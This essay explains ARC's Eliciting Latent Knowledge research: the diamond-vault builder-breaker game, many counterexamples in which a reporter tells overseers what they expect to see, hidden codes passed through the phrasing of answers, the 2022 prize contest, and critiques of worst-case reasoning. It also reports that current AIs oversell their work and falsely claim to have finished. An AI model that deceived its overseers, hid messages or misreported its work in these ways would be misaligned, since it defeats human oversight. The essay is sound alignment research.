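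Christiano and colleagues also thought the test case was less artificial than it looks, because a messy predictor would probably do something like inference in a Bayes net at least some of the time. They had tried other simple kinds of predictor and found that similar counterexamples worked against all of them. They thought it would be strange for a reporter to work on complicated networks but fail on this simple one, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to answer dishonestly.

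In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, a commenter asked why the *people* in the example should reason with Bayes nets. Cotra replied that a world of people who really do reason that way is possible, and alignment should work for them too. The commenter then worried that a strategy designed for Bayes nets might fail for people who reason differently. Cotra answered that such a strategy would win the builder only that round, and the breaker could respond with a more complicated case.

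Working on the Bayes net is therefore a minimum requirement. Starting with a simple case where everyone can see what an honest answer would be is reasonable. But a method that depends on how trained networks are actually organised could fail on a Bayes net and still be useful, so the argument for requiring success on the simple case first is stronger for methods meant to work on every possible predictor.

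### Better training data

The builder next looks for cases where the video would fool the people watching it but somebody else knows what happened. Rewarding the reporter for the true answer in those cases should favour the direct translator.

One option is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the answers. Suppose there are a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator thinks of methods 7, 9 and 42, and uses method 9. An observer thinks of methods 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong.

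The breaker responds with a better human simulator. It reasons as a very thorough observer would, checking for all hundred hacks, so it notices number 9. It makes mistakes only when the predictor has missed the hack, and the direct translator gets those cases wrong too, so the training data still doesn't separate the two reporters. Later, a superhuman AI might corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human knows about. The simulator can't find that hack however thoroughly it searches human ideas, so it reports that all is well.

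The builder can try to fill that gap by having AI assistants teach people about transistors and anything else the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science", which includes reading, arguing and running experiments. They assume that methods such as iterated amplification can make the assistants honest. With the assistants' help, a human operator could carry out much more sophisticated tricks and still give the correct answers.

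The breaker replies that teaching people everything the predictor knows may cost too much. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the network's errors. People learn by making changes that they understand, and there is no particular reason why both processes should be able to learn the same things for the same effort. The authors compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, and that could easily cost much more to train. If assistants able to teach people everything the predictor knows cost far more than the predictor, the strategy isn't competitive. If developers keep to a competitive budget instead, people can't learn some of what the predictor knows, and a simulator that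 uses everything they *could* learn within the budget will still miss some tampering.

This counterexample depends on an unproven claim about learning. The authors admitted that a builder might be able to show that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. But they didn't see how the builder would do it, or how to catch out a breaker who kept answering that people couldn't learn this particular fact from that particular experiment. In the discussion, a commenter who was apparently one of the authors called the step "legitimately less obvious" and pointed out that a reporter can't simulate people together with their AI assistants if each assistant is as capable as the reporter's own AI. The reporter can only do its best with the concepts they would have, and sufficiently hard training questions might still expose it.

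The builder's last option here is imitative generalization, which Christiano had defended and then attacked earlier in the year. It searches for the change to people's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions, instead of teaching them step by step. If it works, it finds knowledge about as efficiently as gradient descent, and people can use the improved net to operate the vault and answer questions.

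The breaker answers with a version of Christiano's earlier story about atoms. The best net might have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted that net wouldn't know how to check whether the diamond was safe. The authors call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world treats as existing.

They didn't think an AI that reasons only about atoms or strings was very likely. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not even be recognisable as concepts. They saw hints of this in large language models, where researchers could make sense of some internal workings but not of many others.

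Once people had the new net, they could study it, and the right match between its nodes and ordinary things might become obvious. The authors compare this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in. It might take us tens of thousands of years to work out the code from inside, but only a few years to understand it once we could read it. The builder would still have to describe how people could recognise the right match for any net the breaker chose. A careless search could easily settle on the human simulator again, because its answers always look right to people.

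### More sensors and new experiments

Other researchers proposed ways to expose tampering from outside the model, and Christiano answered several of them in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One idea was to install extra sensors without training the predictor on them. People would see the extra readings before answering questions, so they would catch some tampering that the main camera missed. Christiano replied that the AI might notice the new sensors or guess where people usually put them. The human simulator could then predict those readings too and give the answer people would give after seeing all the evidence.

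Another idea was to ask an AI for an experiment that would reveal a problem, such as building an X-ray machine to show that the room is empty. But an AI trying to produce alarming evidence could propose an experiment that tampers with the room and creates a problem where there was none.

The builder might hope to tell the two apart by counting steps, because exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. In Christiano's counterexample, an AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering so that people need N steps to expose it. If N is 10, the AI spends 200 steps and people need 10. Faking evidence in a clean room takes at least 100 steps, so the test works. If N is 200, the AI spends 2,100 steps and people need 200, so the room with the most tampering looks safer than an untouched one.

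Christiano claimed only that these failures were possible. He thought it would also be interesting to look for the most likely failures and estimate their probability, but he said he was not doing that.

### Penalising the human simulator

If the data can't separate the reporters, training might do it by penalising some feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks. Training would then minimise

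errors on questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters answer the training questions perfectly, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. Increasing λ doesn't change which one that is.

#### Complexity

The builder penalises complexity because the direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only has to map each human concept to something in the predictor.

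The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the people it imitates. The translator may become more complicated as the predictor grows, with no obvious limit. For illustration, suppose the simulator always costs 1,000,000 units of complexity, while the translator costs 0.001 units for every node in the predictor. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

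| Nodes in the predictor | Cost of the direct translator | Cost of the human simulator | The penalty favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 10 billion | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Human simulator |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Human simulator |

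The penalty favours the honest translator below a billion nodes and the human simulator above that. The builder could train a separate reporter for each question, which would need to translate fewer concepts. If that made the translator's penalty a hundred times smaller, the human simulator would still have the lower penalty above 100 billion nodes.

Christiano and colleagues expect this counterexample to defeat essentially every penalty on complexity. That comes close to calling it decisive, which they never do with any counterexample. They also work through an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each object, so if the patterns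 double in size, its complexity doubles too. The authors assume that the rules people use for predicting objects grow more slowly than this. If so, the translator eventually becomes more complicated than those rules. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which is plausible but unproven in the paper.

They also allow that a method may not fail until a larger scale in a realistic model. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that works on Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work on a messy AI of up to a trillion. That extra factor of a thousand could be very valuable under the reliability standard, since it might cover every system anyone builds for years, but the method still fails the worst-case standard.

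#### Computation time

The builder can penalise slow reporters instead. The human simulator has to reason its way to every answer, while the translator can look the answer up in the predictor. But a very large predictor seems to cause the same trouble as before, because with 10 trillion nodes, even a simple lookup might mean checking a huge number of them.

But the amount of computation the simulator needs might grow too. Some inference problems are so hard that more computation always helps, and the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This could give the honest translator an advantage that lasts as predictors get bigger.

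The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to matter. Extremely hard questions may not help either, because both reporters may fail to find an answer that depends on, for example, reading an encrypted message. The builder needs questions that the simulator takes a long time to answer but the translator can answer quickly. The authors couldn't rule out such a dataset and thought this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones. They would even be happy if the fastest reporter were dishonest but used direct translation somewhere inside it, because they could then try to extract that part.

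#### Downstream variables

The predictor presumably computes that a thief takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so the theft is "upstream" of the video. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter for both its own computation and all the computation needed to produce the values it reads.

Suppose a thief puts up a fake picture and escapes, and later the picture rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the end of the video, because its answer depends on whether people will see the rip.

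The breaker describes a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Right after the tampering, it is clear that people won't believe the diamond is gone, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty will encourage it, and the reporter will wrongly answer "yes" in exactly the cases that matter, when the diamond is stolen and people can't tell.

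To block the shortcut, later proposals limited the reporter to reading a small, fixed set of the predictor's values for each question. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, this can leave the honest reporter unable to answer. A predictor might keep a list of facts in its own internal language, and where it stores each fact might depend on the order in which it detected things. The reporter would then have to search for the fact it needed, and allowing that search brings back the careful thief.

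#### Reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. If it decides whether the diamond is in the room by comparing node 38 with node 187, almost any change to those nodes will make its answers nonsense. The human simulator only reads the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter according to the number of predictors it works with.

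This penalty happens to favor the translator, but there is a better reason to use it. A translator contains a lot of information about its predictor because it relates the predictor's nodes to things people already understand, so the same parameters can help describe both. This could make the translator and predictor together simpler than the simulator and predictor, even if the translator alone is more complicated than the simulator.

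The breaker proposes a simulator that memorises its own predictor. Before each answer, it quickly checks the predictor it is working with and outputs nonsense if that predictor is a different one. It avoids the penalty because it works with only one predictor. Memorising the predictor could take a lot of resources, but not if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, a model of physics might have a vast number of nodes that all follow the same few laws.

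The weak point is that the laws of physics aren't enough to predict a video. The predictor also needs a complex description of how the world starts out, including the people in it. The authors didn't think this would make the penalty work, but they said the question wasn't completely settled.

#### Inconsistency

A human simulator treats each situation separately. It might report tampering when a clue is visible and deny it in an almost identical situation where the clue is hidden. People could notice this inconsistency by comparing its answers across many situations, and training could penalise the inconsistency.

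In a subtler example, repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory is the first step in corrupting the camera. When the predictor detects this pattern, it assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering and a 1 percent chance to a successful defence of the diamond. People see the pattern but don't know what it means, so they put both chances at 1 percent.

The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50 percent chance of looking safe. The human simulator must explain those videos using human beliefs, which make tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so it gives each about a 25 percent chance. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator reports 49 percent and 1 percent, without this strange link. Training could look for such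 links and penalise them.

The breaker's bad reporter starts with the simulator's answers and adjusts them until the suspicious links disappear. Choosing how to adjust them requires finding where human beliefs are wrong, which could mean running the enormous predictor many times. But a much smaller model might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, a model only twice the size of the human one would take comparatively little compute to run. Cheating could then still take less compute than translating honestly.

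The authors call this argument "very far from watertight". A reporter that can't predict which other situations people will compare may have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of them. Answering truthfully might then be the easiest way to stay consistent. The authors thought some consistency check might well give the honest reporter a large advantage, but they hadn't found one.

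### What the authors would still use

None of these penalties solves the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues would use several of them in an emergency. If someone gave them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* reporter reported tampering. Each penalty would only need to produce an honest answer some of the time, and one that accidentally favoured the human simulator would do less harm. The authors thought this might work in practice for ontology mismatches. They expected it to fail for large models that learn or plan internally, because the reporter might have to solve the whole problem again for whatever those models had learned.

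The researchers were probably most excited about seeking a worst-case solution by examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers fit together because it exposes relationships that already exist in the predictor, whereas the human simulator's do mainly because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. If training could detect that difference, cheating might be very hard for a bad reporter. The researchers couldn't yet define a "reason" or say how training would use one, so the breaker had no definite strategy to attack.

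## Early 2022: an open contest and the case that ideas are scarce

The builder and the breaker can play every round of the vault game on paper. Christiano and colleagues saw this as a big advantage, because they could test many training strategies in the time it would take to implement and try one. Many machine learning researchers had told them that alignment theory lacks good feedback, so theorists can't easily tell whether they are making progress. Christiano's group shared this concern but thought the game gave them enough feedback to make real progress.

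Rejecting nearly every idea this quickly also makes new ideas look scarce, and a simple model shows by how much.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that each new idea passes a research group's test with probability p, independently of the others. The group then needs 1/p ideas, on average, to find one that passes. That means 200 ideas if p is 1/200, but only two if p is 1/2. If an idea takes g hours to think of and t hours to test, the average time per success is

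(g + t) / p.

The table below compares two imaginary groups that each take 20 hours to think of an idea. The strict group tests each idea with a four-hour argument on paper, and the lenient group uses a 400-hour experiment.

| | Strict group, p = 1/200 | Lenient group, p = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas needed for one success | 200 | 2 |
| Hours spent thinking of ideas | 4,000 | 40 |
| Hours spent testing them | 800 | 800 |
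| Share of time spent on ideas | 83% | 5% |

If both groups could think of ideas twice as fast, the strict group would save 2,000 hours, or 42 percent of its total, while the lenient group would save 20 hours, or about 2 percent.

Strictness alone doesn't make the first group idea-limited. The probability p determines how many ideas the group needs, but it cancels out of the share of time spent on them, which is g / (g + t). If the strict group had to run a 400-hour experiment on every idea, it would need 84,000 hours per success and would spend only 5 percent of them on ideas, so it would be experiment-limited. The worst-case standard makes ideas look scarce because it lowers both p and t. It lowers p because a single failure story is enough to reject an idea, and t because a story usually takes less time than an experiment.

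Ideas are scarce for anyone who needs a method that passes the strict test. A group with the same ideas but an easier test could hardly notice a shortage.

The model doesn't account for the builder learning from each counterexample, which may make later ideas more likely to pass. Christiano and colleagues also argued that an ambitious goal narrows the search, since far fewer strategies are worth considering. On the other hand, p could be zero. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at all, and if it has none, no number of ideas will be enough.

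### Why a clean experiment rarely changes the verdict

Suppose researchers test a proposal 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate were q, the probability of 300 clean trials would be (1 − q)^300. This drops to 5 percent when q is about 1 percent, so the researchers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n clean trials.

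The limit only covers situations like the ones the researchers sampled. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Three million clean trials would lower the limit to one in a million, but they wouldn't show how the model would behave in 2032 unless the researchers fooled it about the date. For the same reason, trials on today's models can't rule out failure stories about much stronger ones.

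Under the worst-case standard, the effect of an experiment therefore depends on whether the proposal already has a failure story:

| | All trials are clean | A trial fails badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone has a plausible failure story | Still rejected | Still rejected |
| Nobody has a failure story | Still standing | Rejected, unless the builder can fix it |

Only one of the four outcomes changes the verdict, and it requires a proposal that nobody has broken on paper. ARC had no such proposal for ELK when the contest began.

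Christiano still wanted people to run experiments. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), he proposed taking a language model trained on a lot of English and French but few translations, and training it to answer English questions about French sentences. People would check its answers about grammar with a textbook and about word meanings with a dictionary, but pretend they couldn't check its answers about tone. Bilingual speakers would then grade the answers about tone. The model already uses tone to predict the next word, so the experiment tests whether its answers reflect that information.

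He guessed that honesty about grammar and word meanings wouldn't carry over to tone by itself. It seemed more likely to carry over if people also rewarded plausible-sounding answers about tone, since that would leave only models that told the truth or bluffed well. He put the chance of a strong positive result at around 50 percent.

Neither result would have changed ARC's verdict on ELK. Christiano expected models to eventually learn to give people the answers they want to hear, much as the human simulator does, but he didn't expect this from models like GPT-3. So a good result wouldn't ease his worry about stronger models, and a bad one would probably have a more mundane cause. The model's training data also contained many honest answers about French and few convincing bluffs, which might make honesty unusually easy to learn. To avoid this, he suggested using a model that plays StarCraft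 and was trained without any text about the game.

The experiment could still change people's expectations. Christiano thought good results should eventually make pessimists more hopeful, and convincing bluffs would seriously challenge the most optimistic views. Someone using the reliability standard would treat such results as some of the best evidence available, whereas ARC could use them mainly to decide how much to worry.

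Christiano allowed three cases in which experiments matter even for a worst-case proposal. Researchers may need to measure how much more an aligned system costs than an unaligned one. They may also need to check an assumption, for example that models can easily learn to predict some aspect of human preferences. Here a clean result is evidence about stronger models, because if a 2021 model can do a task, later ones probably can too. Finally, experiments can reveal failures nobody thought of, or facts that make alignment easier.

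Another reason ARC started on paper was that models at the time were too weak to show some of the problems it cared about. Christiano and colleagues worried that there might be little time between when these problems became easy to study and when someone urgently needed a solution.

### The contest

In January 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder. It had only two researchers at the time, Christiano and Mark Xu, and mostly wanted to find people to hire. Holden Karnofsky, an ARC board member, urged people to enter even if they didn't expect to work there. He argued that plenty of money and talent was available to reduce the risks from AI, but that little of it could be put to good use while nobody knew how hard alignment would be or which projects would help. He thought much of the other work depended on progress in theoretical research like ARC's.

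In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that handled every counterexample ARC had already described, even if it didn't solve ELK. To defeat such a proposal, the breaker would need to add something new to the test case. ARC listed nine features of a difficult case, such as a predictor vastly bigger than the human model and tampering that no later action could expose. It offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

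If several people sent in similar ideas during the contest, ARC might publish a counterexample that later entries would also have to handle. ARC also warned that the rules weren't fully precise and that it would award prizes at its own discretion.

The first round covered proposals that arrived before January 14. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and $70,000 in prizes for eight of them. Karnofsky would have won $15,000, but he was ineligible as a board member. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, including the time to understand the problem. He had almost no formal technical education, though he had talked with Christiano about AI safety many times. He didn't think his proposals were real progress on alignment, but he felt he had understood the problem.

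The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals by the deadline in mid-February. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, had received 99 entries over four rounds between 2017 and 2019, according to LessWrong. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No entry won the $50,000 prize.

Whether good ideas look scarce in these results depends on the test applied. About one in six of the 197 entries won a prize, mainly for getting past every counterexample on ARC's list, but none solved ELK in the worst case. The one-in-six figure is rough, because ARC said it made many fuzzy judgement calls and was slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest.

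ARC also found people through the contest. Jacob Hilton won two awards in the first round, one of them shared, and *Returning to ARC* names him as ARC's vice-president of research in 2026.

### What people proposed

When two scenes look the same on video but the diamond is gone in only one of them, the human simulator gives the same answers for both and the direct translator doesn't. Several proposals therefore rewarded reporters whose answers vary more.

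The breaker's bad reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. The Alignment Research Center had already listed a counterexample of this kind, so the best of these proposals received honourable mentions.

Other builders required the answers to be useful. A second AI would read them and attempt a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would get a reward if the answers helped. Random answers should be much less helpful than honest ones. But the breaker's reporter could use its choice of phrasing as a hidden code to pass information to the second AI. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so it gave these proposals only honourable mentions as well.

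Some entrants blocked the code by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency. The breaker could then hide information in details that nothing else determines, such as events on the far side of the moon. A builder can drop questions about the moon, but whether someone has tampered with the camera may be just as hard to determine from the video. ARC thought this counterexample required a substantial new assumption about the world, so it awarded these proposals prizes.

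Another group of proposals penalised sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next try, then a quarter. On the tenth try, the screen goes up between two frames of the video and nobody sees it. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe.

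This depends on similar situations having similar descriptions inside the predictor. The breaker imagines a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes its meaning. An honest reporter would then also have to give very different answers for similar descriptions, and the penalty might favour the human simulator.

ARC said machine learning researchers commonly hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later step is small. One proposal close to this idea trained a series of slightly stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalised large differences between successive reporters. The breaker answers that a predictor may start using an entirely new way of modelling the world. Even if the predictor relies on the new model only slightly at first, an honest reporter needs a whole new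 translation for it. Adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler, which would make the reporter honest about some things and not others.

The strangest counterexample was to a proposal in which the predictor hands some of its work to a second AI that reasons the way people do. The builder hoped that the predictor would have to describe the situation honestly to get useful help. In the breaker's counterexample, the predictor describes an imaginary room where a computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The second AI works out what the computer will do, so the predictor gets its result without honestly describing the real room.

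ARC's summary sorts about 90 percent of the entries into families, including these:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
| --- | --- |
| Penalise reporters that would help another model predict what people believe | A human simulator scrambled so that no other model can use it |
| Compress the predictor's state until it can answer questions but not reveal what people would believe | The best compression may itself rely on a human simulator |
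| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter treats a small change in one place as a coded instruction about what to pretend |
| Train on the judgements of better and better evaluators | The reporter may imitate a very good evaluator who still misses some tampering |
| Train in simulations where people know the truth | Realistic simulations are very hard to build, and honesty may not carry over to the real world |
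| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | Human simulators can agree with each other |

ARC was less sure of some of these answers. For instance, it didn't know whether the counterexample to compression was computationally feasible, and it thought compression did make a bad reporter's job harder.

In the discussion under the results, one entrant challenged the scrambled simulator. ARC's extreme example of scrambling was indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it practically impossible to tell which of two programs with the same size and behavior a scrambled version came from. The known methods require enormous amounts of computation, and the entrant cited an estimate that scrambling a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers would take about 10^27 years. ARC replied that scrambling should increase the computation only by a fixed factor, and that the gap between the human simulator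 and the direct translator can be larger than any fixed factor. The entrant accepted that this was enough under the contest's rules, but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice.

### Why so many entries looked alike

The Alignment Research Center wrote that most contest entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated "how much convergence there would be". This suggests that having more people work on the problem may not produce many new ideas.

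Ecologists use similar reasoning to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If most of the second catch have marks, there probably aren't many other fish in the pond. ARC's earlier ideas are like the first catch and the contest is like the second. But the method assumes that the two catches are independent, and these weren't. The entrants had read ARC's report, including its examples, counterexamples and way of dividing up the problem. ARC had also directed their search by telling them that better training data probably wouldn't be enough and that a solution would probably have to use the model's internal structure.

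ARC's sorting may also have made the entries look more alike than they were. ARC grouped them by counterexample, so two quite different ideas could end up in the same family if the same counterexample defeated both.

One entrant thought this had happened to a proposal that reversed the usual direction of the reporter. Most reporters start from the predictor's internal state, z, and produce an answer. This one learned how likely each state would be if a given answer, A, to a question, Q, were true. It would then choose the answer with the highest value of

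P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A).

The entrant argued that honesty would take less computation here, because going from the answer "a diamond" to a state that contains a diamond is fairly direct. Training would penalise the extra computation needed to go from that answer to every scene in which a person would *say* "a diamond".

ARC had grouped this with the proposals that hidden codes defeat. The entrant replied that a code wouldn't help, because the method tries to model the predictor's state accurately and gets no reward for informative answers. After a long exchange, ARC's representative realised they had been reading a different submission by the same person. They agreed the right one looked more promising than the proposals in that group, and sketched a new counterexample that they thought would probably work but hadn't yet made precise. So testing an idea on paper can be slow and take a lot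 of attention from the few people who know the game well. With 197 proposals to judge, their time may have been scarcer than ideas.

The convergence also makes the contest weaker evidence of how hard ELK is. If the entries were independent, 197 failures in a row would put the chance that a new idea succeeds below about 1.5 percent, by the rule of three. But ARC's summary describes 16 families, and if those amounted to only 16 separate tries, the limit would be about 17 percent. Both limits apply only to ideas like those submitted.

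The contest was also a small test of whether adding people to the problem produces new ideas. If every entry took as long as Karnofsky's 20 to 30 hours, the total would be two to three years of full-time work for one person, though many probably took less. Someone at ARC said that a newcomer with a technical degree who produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours would be a pretty good fit for alignment research, and expected many existing alignment researchers to need less than one hour. A contest of this size can show which ideas people reach first, but not what a large group of specialists would find over several years.

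People may also do better when they can build on each other's ideas. In the discussion under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, someone who had won a prize for an earlier proposal estimated that they would have been only half as likely to think of it without a comment by Scott Viteri. They suggested giving Viteri 25 percent of the prize, based on the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit that averages each person's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he joins first, because his comment alone wins nothing, and he raises the chance of success from 50 to 100 percent if he joins second, so his average contribution is 25 percent. Viteri also won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

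So the contest supports a limited version of the claim that ideas are scarce. Paying more newcomers to read the same report and work mostly alone would probably produce many of the same proposals. The contest is much weaker evidence about people who start from a different description of the problem. It also can't show whether the worst-case standard is the right test, because ARC chose the test and judged the results.

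### What Christiano expected after the ideas

Christiano didn't expect ideas to be the bottleneck forever. In 2021 he wrote that once a proposal survived on paper, the applied work would probably be orders of magnitude larger than the theory. People would have to write and debug code, collect data and deal with the ways real training differs from the version on paper. If the theory took the 4,800 hours of the strict group above and the applied work took 100 times as long, the theory would be about 1 percent of the total. A missing idea could still delay much of the applied work, because people need a method before they can implement and debug it.

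He also saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work mattered. If so, more theorists would mostly produce more rejected proposals. He therefore wanted theory and applied work to go on in parallel, partly to give people practice and partly to find surprises early. Roughly even odds of a big insight are a good reason for some people to work on theory, but a weak reason for the whole field to wait for it.

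### The forecast for 2022

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving ELK or understanding clearly why it is hard. Christiano gave a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change their whole picture of the problem.

In March 2022, in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's contest results, Xu said they were on track. After about nine months on ELK, they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found any fundamental obstacle. He gave about a one-in-three chance that the whole problem could be solved in the worst case. He didn't expect to settle for an easier version until they found a counterexample showing why the original was impossible, or had worked for a long time without tangible progress.

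In November, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a new approach, still using the example of the diamond in the vault. Around the same time, the center published a paper on how to formalise the presumption of independence, which roughly means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The center called this open problem central to its work on ELK.

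By the end of the year, ARC had neither a solution nor a clear account of why ELK is hard. It did have a new approach and a more precise question to work on, and because it had never defined "significant progress", it could argue that these counted. On a plain reading, though, the forecast was too optimistic.

Later remarks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggest the same. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a researcher who first interned there in 2022 wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen, mostly because ARC had adopted a more specific goal. ARC's later public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, asks people to improve existing algorithms.

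## What critics say the rule discards

In December 2021, the month ARC published the vault game, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. He thought alignment researchers often confused several different reasons for assuming the worst, and he had just noticed himself doing so. He wasn't writing about ARC in particular.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

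Shlegeris would answer someone who calls a failure story far-fetched differently depending on the reason for telling it:

| Reason | Example | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something is searching for your mistakes | An unaligned AI proposes actions, and ten clever people look for hidden dangers in them | The action is unusual, but a powerful search will find it |
| Most of the options are bad | Most of the models that training could find are misaligned | It's actually likely, so let's argue about the odds |
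| You want a general solution | Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message | Perhaps, but a solution for this case should work in easier ones too |
| Your work matters most if things go worse than you expect | Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely works on the cases where the odds are even | Yes, but this is where I can do the most good |
| Many unlikely problems could each cause harm | A terrorist joins the team that labels the training data | It probably won't happen, but there may be a hundred problems like it |

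The last two reasons depend on simple arithmetic. If each of a hundred independent problems has a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

The argument about where work matters most assumes that the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent. A small step forward therefore raises p about 25 times as much at even odds as it does at either of those extremes. On this argument, people should prepare for worlds where the odds are closer to even than they expect, which are worse worlds if they expect success and better ones if they expect failure.

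Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do. ARC's rule mostly addresses the second question. Christiano wants a general solution and never claimed that most of his failure stories were likely, so calling them improbable doesn't answer him. But knowing that a method has failed the test isn't enough to judge how worried to be about it.

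### Training is not an adversary

Shlegeris had caught himself mistakenly reasoning about training as if it were an adversary. A misaligned AI looks for a way past its overseers, so blocking only some of its options achieves little. But gradient descent doesn't search for ways to cause harm, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might find, not on whether any exist. If half of those models were aligned, he argued, people would have a 50 percent chance of surviving.

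Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful and would fool the overseers. An AI that picked a plan at random would almost never pick a harmful one. An AI that searches ten million random plans for a harmful one will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000,

which is about 99.995 percent. Now suppose that training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous model. A developer who trains one model faces only that one-in-a-million risk, because nothing is looking for the dangerous model.

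ARC's rule doesn't account for how likely a failure is. In the vault game, the breaker only has to describe a bad reporter that training *could* produce. A method that cut the chance of getting a human simulator from 50 percent to 1 percent would still lose, even though it would remove most of the danger.

The best reply is that training selects models, though without any intent to do harm. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter, and training will tend to produce it even if such models are rare. *Returning to ARC* describes a more worrying case, in which an AI that wants to be used as widely as possible does whatever it takes to look aligned in every evaluation. If a capable model drifted towards such a goal, training would reward the change, and further training might make the model smarter without correcting the goal.

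Developers also select models by adjusting their methods until something seems to work better, which Christiano calls "grad student descent". Suppose 1 percent of training runs produce a deceptive model that passes every safety test, and only 20 percent of the other models pass. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will end up with a deceptive one with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2),

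or about 4.8 percent. The tests have made the deceptive model almost five times as likely. Shlegeris is right that frequency matters, but the relevant frequency is the one after all this selection, and that is hard to estimate in advance.

Milder forms of misalignment are already common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on harder tasks. This behavior makes it harder to assume that training usually gives developers what they want, but it is weak evidence of how often training would produce a model that plots against its overseers.

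Some of Shlegeris's readers also discussed whether worst-case goals are achievable. One, who had written a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, expected most such assumptions to make the problem impossible. That reader was more optimistic that many assumptions grounded in experiments would hold up to human-level AI. Another commenter thought it depended on the goal. No algorithm can predict accurately in every possible world, but some can guarantee low regret, which means doing almost as well as the best strategy from a fixed list. The commenter hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner was a similarly modest goal, though it remained to be seen whether anyone could achieve it.

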